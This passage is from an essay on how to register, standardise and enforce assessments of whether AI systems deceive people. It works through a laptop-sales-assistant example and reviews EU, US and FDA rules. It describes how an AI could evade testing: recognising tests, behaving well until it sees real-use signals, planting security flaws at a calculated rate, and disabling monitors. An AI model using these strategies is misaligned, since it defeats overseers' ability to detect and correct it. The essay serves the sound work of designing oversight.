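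For the rebuilt laptop assistant, this works well for belief. The assessor edits the stock record, sees that the message is still "sound", and concludes that the product as a whole does not believe what it says. But the test of intention fails because the writer follows the note for both parts buyers and perfect-order customers, so the assessor finds no difference and reaches the verdict "not deceptive". Only the coach adapts to sales, and it does so over weeks. The assessor would have to run the whole product for that long with simulated customers who reward honest notes, and see whether the coach changes its tip.

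Assessors are also limited in what they can recognise as harm. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses an AI that can "pretend", meaning it serves its own ends in a way the evaluator can't distinguish from compliance. For example, the assistant might replace "sound" with "ready to take home today", and a program that sorts messages would then record no claim about the laptop's condition. Volunteers who read the message might still buy as though the laptop were sound, so the variable set should include the recipient's behaviour.

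An assessment that uses variables of this kind also misses deception inside the product. If the shop had added the writer to supervise the inspector, the shop would want to know that the inspector was misleading the writer.

### Deriving the variables by experiment

A plan could register a procedure for finding out which variables are decisions and utilities, instead of fixing them in advance. The most obvious candidate is the procedure from Kenton and colleagues. For each possible arrow, the experimenter changes one variable or mechanism and checks whether another responds, while holding everything else fixed. The experimenter then cuts variables off from their effects. If the coach still adapts to a change in how sales come about when nothing further depends on sales, it values sales for their own sake. If it stops adapting once its tips have no effect, it was adapting for the sake of what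 the tips achieved. Finally, the procedure groups connected decisions and utilities into agents.

This takes many experiments. The rebuilt assistant has eight variables and eight mechanisms, which make 240 ordered pairs. Even if each had only two settings, the other 14 could take 16,384 combinations for each pair, or almost four million in all. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually need further assumptions.

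Their proof that the procedure finds the correct diagram already needs five. In rough terms, these are:

1. Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Every agent responds optimally to every change.
3. An agent doesn't switch between equally good policies without a reason.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of something valued in itself.
5. The experimenter can replace the rule behind any variable with any other rule, in a way that the agents can respond to.

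Language models answer partly at random and often don't give the best response, so the second and third assumptions are doubtful for the laptop assistant. The fifth assumption would require customers who respond in every conceivable way, and time for the coach to adapt to each. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still identify real decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions.

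The procedure also has known failures. If all three agents earned 1 per sale, it would merge them into one agent. This would suit an assessor who cared only about customers, but it would hide the fact that the inspector misled the writer.

The other failure is easier to exploit. Suppose the coach sets the writer's bonus for each sale instead of giving tips. The writer can't see the bonus for a particular conversation, but it has learned the coach's usual rate. The coach's choice affects the writer's pay, and the writer's message affects the coach's earnings, but no path runs from the coach's choice to its own earnings within a single conversation. The procedure therefore labels that choice a chance event, so the coach could not count as intending anything, even if it had set the bonus to encourage lies.

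Kenton and colleagues believe that the arrows are correct in both cases and that the procedure goes wrong when it assigns the labels. The arrows could therefore be used to check a registered variable set, but they would be a poor replacement for one because someone still has to list the variables before the procedure can begin. If the experiments reveal an arrow that the registered model lacks, such as one showing that customers' reactions influence the coach's tips, the assessor should have to explain it.

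### Amending the standard

A standards body could also revise the variable set as new designs appear and number each edition. Before a new edition took effect, assessors would run a bridging study, applying the old and new editions to the same products. If the new edition only adds variables for memory, products without memory should get the same verdict under both. If they don't, the new edition has changed something else.

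The US Food and Drug Administration has a related method for medical devices that change after approval. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker of an AI device describe the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. If the agency authorises this plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The 2024 edition of the guidance divided the protocol for changes into data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures.

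RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reported that planned changes had to be specific and keep the device within its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that an authorised plan does not allow autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes the provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A shop could register "improvements to memory" and later claim this covered the coach. A good change plan for the laptop assistant might allow new products and a newer language model, provided that the assessor repeated the registered tests. Adding a coach would need a fresh assessment, because it changes whose decisions count.

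Fibresolve's update followed one of these plans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include staff of the program's maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. Both differences could be due to chance. The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points, and that the new version still met the minimum standards set for the original. Without those minimums, performance could drop a few points with each update and every update could still pass.

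In the published figures, each version flagged 63 patients, but the two gave different results for ten patients. A bridging study should therefore report the verdict for each product, because the number of "deceptive" verdicts could likewise stay the same while some products gained a clearance and others lost one.

The comparison with medicine is limited because an amendment to a deception standard changes the measure itself. When Fibresolve changed, the diagnosis used to judge it stayed the same, and surgical tissue supported that diagnosis for 94.7% of patients. Deception has no equivalent of surgical tissue to show whether the old or the new edition of a standard is right. If a new design doesn't fit the old edition at all, there is no old-edition result to compare with the new one.

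A developer with an unusual product also has a reason to propose an amendment that would let the product pass the assessment. Whoever approves amendments should treat the target proposition and reference policy much as the FDA treats intended use, and refuse to change either through an amendment presented as a technical update.

### When no verdict is possible

If a standard does not yet fit a new design, the assessor can report "not assessable". Vishwarupe and colleagues use a similar default for safety claims and distinguish two reasons for it. The auditor may lack access, money or tools, or the task may exist only as a test, so nobody can say what it would look like in ordinary use. They ask the auditor to state which reason applies and what evidence would settle the claim.

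The effect of this verdict depends on whether regulators allow unassessable products to be sold. If they do, developers gain by building systems that no plan fits. In the earlier calculation, a deceptive system had a 10% chance of passing under a plan registered blind, but an unassessable one would always reach customers. If regulators ban these products, an honest company with a new design has to wait until somebody extends the standard, and its established competitors may be slow to help.

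Restricted use seems better than either. When Fibresolve lacks the data that its new network needs, it uses the version that regulators have already authorised. The shop could similarly keep its last assessed assistant for questions about a laptop's condition and let the new one answer questions about delivery.

### Systems built to pass

A public standard can also change the systems it measures. Under the specimen plan, an assistant passes if it calls faulty laptops "sound" as often to parts buyers as to customers who want perfect order. A shop that knows this can train its assistant to lie to the parts buyers too, so that it passes by deceiving more people. If one customer in fifty wants parts and one laptop in five is faulty, the shop loses a sale in 0.4% of conversations by lying to parts buyers, but gains one in 19.6% by lying to everyone else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which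 holds that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

Volkswagen did something similar on purpose when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an unplanned case. Researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to keep them from copying themselves too quickly, but checked the rate only in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy quickly in all the others.

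Kovařík and colleagues calculate what tests can reveal about a system that behaves strategically. An AI coding assistant faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks, in which it wants to plant as many security flaws as possible. If it can't distinguish tests from real tasks and remembers nothing between them, it has to choose a single probability p of planting a flaw. The expected number of flaws in real tasks is

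(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

which is highest when p is 1/1001. The AI then has a 37% chance of passing, and would plant about ten flaws if it did. If it can recognise every test, it always passes and can plant a flaw in all 10,000 tasks.

An AI can evade an assessment even if it can only sometimes tell real tasks from tests. If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign, such as a completed card payment, the AI can behave well until it sees one, and no number of extra tests will catch it. An assistant that remembers its assessment can do this more easily, because it can infer that later customers are probably real.

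The o3 experiment suggests that test recognition already affects how some models behave. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. Test recognition weakens a verdict of "not deceptive" more than one of "deceptive", because a model found to have deceived someone in a test has still shown that it can, though not how often it does so in use.

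One proposal is to publish the variables but withhold the test cases. Developers would know what the standard requires, and critics could object to it. Withholding the cases would make private testing harder. It should also prevent a model from memorising the answers, which is a risk because developers train language models on much of the internet. Kovařík and colleagues call for research on tests that resist such leaks, and Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest regularly replacing the secret parts.

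Withholding the cases would not stop the shop from training its assistant to lie to parts buyers, because the shop could learn all it needs from the published interventions. The assessor would have to keep some interventions secret as well. In one test the customer might want spare parts, and in another the shop might offer the assistant a bonus for every fault it reports. The assessor could deposit the secret interventions with an independent body before testing and publish them once they were no longer in use, so that the plan would still be a commitment.

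An auditor can also check records of real sales. Technicians eventually find out which laptops were faulty, so the auditor can count how often the assistant had called those laptops sound. If the rate is 5% in tests and 25% in sales, the tests are no longer a good guide to what customers hear. The auditor should choose which sales to examine, because Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a developer that alone defines ordinary use keeps the information advantage the audit is supposed to remove.

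## Who could set and enforce a standard?

An auditor who wants to choose which sales to examine needs a way to make the shop hand over its records. Medicine had a similar problem with trial registration. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) complained that registration was largely voluntary and that registries held only a small proportion of trials. Its 11 member journals announced that they would stop considering unregistered trials for publication.

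The rule required researchers to register a trial before the first patient joined, and it covered trials that began enrolling on or after 1 July 2005 (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Is this clinical trial fully registered?*). ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the rule, 22,714 a month after it took effect, and more than 40,000 by April 2007 (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007, *Update on Trials Registration*). Sponsors had feared that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition, but they complied, presumably because they needed to publish in the leading journals, which could do without any one trial.

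In 2007 the editors extended their rule to small early trials, which they had exempted two years before. They required registries to be independent of for-profit interests and rejected registrations with missing or uninformative entries.

Later that year, the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which made registration a legal duty for many drug and device trials. The act also requires sponsors to post their results, usually within a year of finishing, and allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. Enforcement has been weak. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021.

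Journals were able to make researchers register trials because an editor can reject a paper on an unregistered trial without going to court. But some of the same journals did little when Goldacre and colleagues showed them that published trials had departed from their plans. A deception registry may therefore need one body to require registration and another to compare reports with the plans.

### What AI rules now require

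No law or official guideline described below requires an assessor to register a causal model before testing for deception. Some address deception, and others address how to plan an evaluation.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule against the laptop assistant's behaviour. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these have the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The person must also take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, but the article does not specify what the system should be assumed to have done instead. The shop could argue that customers would have bought the faulty laptops even if the assistant had said nothing. A court would have to choose whether to compare the assistant's behaviour with truthful reporting or with silence, just as an assessor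 does. It would also have to decide whether a faulty laptop is a significant harm.

A separate EU code of practice covers general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the assistant. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must support its conclusion, its result must hold in real conditions, and others must be able to repeat it. An assessment that used silence as the reference policy could meet all three. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models, and the Commission can fine them.

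The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Including a variable set in such a standard would be a powerful way to enforce it, but an ordinary AI sales assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. The committee writing the standards also missed its original deadline of April 2025.

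In the United States, most of the relevant guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft called AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A second draft followed in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says the second draft helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That suits a company checking whether a product meets its needs, but it is the opposite of a standardized variable set. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains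 by using it. None of these drafts is a standard for testing deception.

NIST has also tried out one safeguard that a deception standard would need, which is testing models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that does this, starting with models that process both images and text. An agency that can keep this test data secret could probably do the same for customer messages.

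The guidance from the International Network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, covers planning in more detail. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first document of this kind. Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring before they develop or run a test. If they adjust the protocol between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An assessor who followed this advice would have to disclose a switch from truthful reporting to silence. However, the guidance excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and include deception assessments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, belongs to the network but has no legal power to make a developer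 submit to a test.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint international standards. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can meet it without testing any of those systems for deception in the causal sense. New ISO standards usually take about three years to develop. To speed up standards development, NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to write "zero drafts" of AI standards. One of these drafts concerns testing, and NIST's *Outline* asks reviewers how its approach would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance.

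### State laws and voluntary promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Under the law, the developer judges whether an act was deceptive, which leaves some room for motivated model choice. If a model disables a monitoring program, the developer could say the model was trying to finish a task and that avoiding the monitor was a side effect.

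Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern who assesses AI systems. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register could exclude auditors with a record of dishonesty, but an honest auditor would still have to choose a reference policy.

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems work as the designers intended. This is a poor test for deception, because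 if the shop's engineers wanted their assistant to sell as many laptops as possible, it would be working as intended when it called every laptop "sound".

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group, has 120 days from early October to make recommendations, including on standards. It could recommend that auditors register their plans, because each company and its auditor will otherwise be able to agree in private on what question the audits promised in the accord will examine.

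### Could conferences or customers do it?

AI conferences could copy the medical editors and refuse any paper claiming that a model does or doesn't deceive people unless the researchers registered their causal choices first. A programme committee could introduce such a rule within a year, and reviewers would at least understand the methods.

This would work best on academic critics, who need publications. A drug company also benefits from an article in a respected journal, because doctors read it before prescribing. But the shop can put its clearance on its own website and sell just as many laptops. Conferences therefore have less power over AI developers than journals had over drug companies.

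Customers may have more power to enforce a standard. A government department, or a retail chain buying AI sales assistants for 500 shops, could refuse to consider any product without a registered assessment. They would need a standard to cite in the contract, because few buyers could write a causal model themselves. NIST expects evaluation practices like those in AI 800-2 to inform purchasing decisions, so this route is realistic even while the guidance is voluntary. Enforcement through contracts would not help someone who buys a laptop from one of the shops, because shoppers never sign a contract for the assistant.

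### Four tests

A body that sets or enforces a standard needs enough technical skill to recognise a bad causal model. It should be independent of the developers it judges, and it needs the legal power to make them take part. The body must be able to revise the standard before new designs make it useless. The ratings below are judgements based on how each candidate now works.

| Candidate | Technical competence | Independence from developers | Legal force | Speed of revision |
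|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and code of practice | Medium | Medium to high | High for general-purpose models | Medium |
| CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC | Medium | Low to medium | Only where a law or contract relies on the standard | Low |
| NIST | High | Medium | None | High |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Medium to high | None | High |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Varies | Low | None | Unclear |
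| Conferences and journals | High | Medium | None, but they can reject papers | High |

Most of the bodies that can move quickly lack legal force. To get around this, a technical institute could write the variable set and a regulator could require its use. The law could refer to whichever edition is current, so that legislators would not have to vote each time a product gained a feature such as memory. But it would then matter a great deal who controlled the institute.

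Companies can easily capture a standards committee without bribing anyone, because they can pay employees to attend meetings for years, while a consumer group may struggle to send anyone. An employee of a company that sells assistants could propose silence as the standard reference policy and defend it sincerely. The committee should publish the name and employer of whoever proposed each entry. It should also reserve seats for people who represent the recipients of AI messages, since the standard is meant to protect those recipients.

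Government bodies also face political pressure. The part of NIST that evaluates advanced models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

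Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties could bring the center more influence and money. Either could happen, but a center that does not publish its findings would be a weak enforcer of registered plans, because nobody outside the center could compare its verdicts with the plans.

### Who pays the assessor?

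CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Even the British budget would not cover assessing every AI sales assistant, so developers will probably have to pay for most assessments, and the danger is that they will also choose the assessor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes separating the two through a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to audits. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system. The shop would still pay part of the cost, but it could not hire the firm that preferred Model 2 or drop one that returned "deceptive".

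Good evidence for this kind of arrangement comes from pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution.

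The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would have been enough. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot. A second team can check a pollution reading against a right answer, but a deception verdict depends on the assessor's causal model. Registering a full plan helps because a second assessor can then run the same kinds of conversation with the same reference policy and see whether the verdict holds.

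The weakness of the American proposal is that developers can stay out. Suppose 100 companies each sell an AI sales assistant, and half of the assistants are deceptive. All 50 honest companies join, along with 10 of the deceptive ones. If one deceptive system in ten passes, the clearinghouse catches nine of the 50 deceptive systems, and 40 are never tested. Buyers could learn to distrust any product that has not been assessed, but that would also hurt honest companies that can't afford the fee. A compulsory fee based on revenue would avoid both problems, though it would need a law.

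The clearinghouse could also use some of the money to test critics' claims. If an assigned auditor repeated the critic's registered plan, readers would not have to rely on an assessor chosen by either side.

### What should a registry publish?

Public reports of AI tests leave out much of what a registry would need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects results from many sources and displays them in a common format. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test, such as how randomly the model chose its words.

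In matched reports, third parties supplied these details 16.6% of the time and developers 0.0%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. These differences are a reason to be cautious about any single assessment, even if its causal model is sound.

The cards record what happened in a test, but not what the assessor committed to beforehand. Reuel and colleagues included pre-registration and pilot runs in their wider reporting framework, but left them out of the cards because published reports rarely mention such decisions. They expect registries to record them instead. The cards are also voluntary and allow blank fields, because researchers have tended to ignore long forms. A plan for a deception assessment, however, should not count as registered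 unless it specifies a reference policy.

A card linked to a dated plan would let readers compare the two in minutes. Linked cards would also help with the test of sponsor bias proposed earlier, because each card already records whether the evaluator was the developer, an outside party or both, though it would still need an entry for who paid.

Developers will want some of this information kept confidential because a plan may reveal an unreleased product. Critics may want the same, since their plans may tell the developer which conversations to prepare for. US law makes a similar allowance for medical devices. The public registry can withhold the details of a device's trial until the FDA clears or approves the device. But a device that fails its trial may never be cleared or approved, so the details of failed trials, which the public most needs to know, can stay hidden longest.

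A deception registry should use a fixed deadline instead. It could publish the product's name, the sponsor and the causal choices at registration. It could hold back the test conversations until the assessor reports or a year has passed, whichever comes first. If the product is still secret, the registry could withhold its name for the same period. It should also publish how many plans each developer has registered for a product, so that developers can't hide failed ones.

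The registry can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, to show that nobody has altered the hidden part of the plan. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so a matching code shows that the file is unchanged.

### Making developers defend their assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests instead that developers be required to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, without having to follow a standard model. Outside experts would then review the justifications. The regulator could halt development if the justifications were inadequate or the tests revealed unacceptable danger.

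The proposal concerns dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but its three assumptions about existing models apply to the laptop assistant with little change:

- **The evaluators have considered every relevant threat.** The assistant might avoid the word "sound" and mislead customers in some other way.
- **A system that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous one.** For deception, the shop would have to argue that an assistant that passes the intention test does not deceive customers in use. A fixed habit of saying "sound" would make this false.
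- **The evaluators have drawn out everything the system can do.** An assistant that recognises tests might behave better in them.

A deception version would add the causal choices. The shop would have to write that silence is a fair comparison and explain why, and an expert could reply that the law requires the shop to disclose known faults. This protects against private testing better than registration alone, because the developer would need a model that clears the assistant and that the reviewers accept. In the earlier example with 20 independent models, the developer's chance of clearing a deceptive system would fall from 88% to 41% if the reviewers would accept only 5 of the models, and to 10% if they would accept only one.

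Declarations should also adapt to new designs faster than a common standard can. When the shop adds a coach to its assistant, it can declare new assumptions the same week. But the shop could also write its assumptions after seeing the verdict, so the regulator should require the declaration before testing starts.

The main difficulty is deciding how strict the reviewers should be. Barnett and Thiergart think that high-risk development should continue only if the assumptions are very likely to hold, and they argue that nobody can currently justify many of them, especially for AI systems that act on their own. Applied literally, the rule would stop a lot of development. Someone who thinks the risks are catastrophic could consistently accept that, but a regulator under commercial pressure might accept weak justifications instead, which would make the reviews worthless. For a shop's AI assistant,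 a milder penalty would be easier to enforce. If the shop can't defend its assumptions, the verdict should be "not assessable", and the shop should not let the assistant answer questions about a laptop's condition.

The proposal also puts the whole burden on developers. If a critic publishes a finding of deception, the same experts should ask the critic why turning every customer away was a sensible comparison.

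### Auditing more than the finished system

Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) works backwards from the effects of an AI system, through its behaviour, capabilities and training, to the institutions that governed the people who built it. It uses "causal" to describe this chain, and does not give equations for deciding whether a system deceived someone. It proposes five kinds of audit: evaluations of the system itself, and audits of its security, deployment, training design and governance.

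Unlike the specimen plan, a training design audit could show how the laptop assistant might have developed a fixed habit of saying "sound". The auditor might find that the engineers had rewarded the assistant for sales without checking whether its messages were true. In July 2026, Apollo Research went further and argued that outside evaluations of training runs should become standard for the most advanced systems. An auditor would need access to the developer's records, and only a law or a contract could guarantee that access.

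The framework also gives a rule for when to repeat an assessment. It defines a system's "affordances" as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access, and recommends an audit of any proposal to change them. Under this rule, the shop would need an audit before giving the assistant a memory or letting it set prices. The rule is easier to apply than one about "significant" updates, because an engineer can usually say what new things the system will be able to do. It would not cover every important change, since retraining the assistant on last year's sales could alter its behaviour without giving it any new affordance.

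Apollo Research's framework would base the amount of auditing on a system's capabilities and affordances. That is reasonable for catastrophic risks, the framework's focus, but a simple assistant that can access only a stock record can still mislead a million customers. For consumer products, the amount of auditing should also depend on how many people rely on the system's statements.

Because these audits examine how a company builds and runs its products, a regulator could sometimes act without waiting for a verdict on intent. If an auditor found that the shop rewarded its assistant for sales and never compared its messages with the stock record, the regulator could order the shop to start making that comparison. A food inspector can likewise order a restaurant to fix its fridge without proving that the cook meant to harm anyone.
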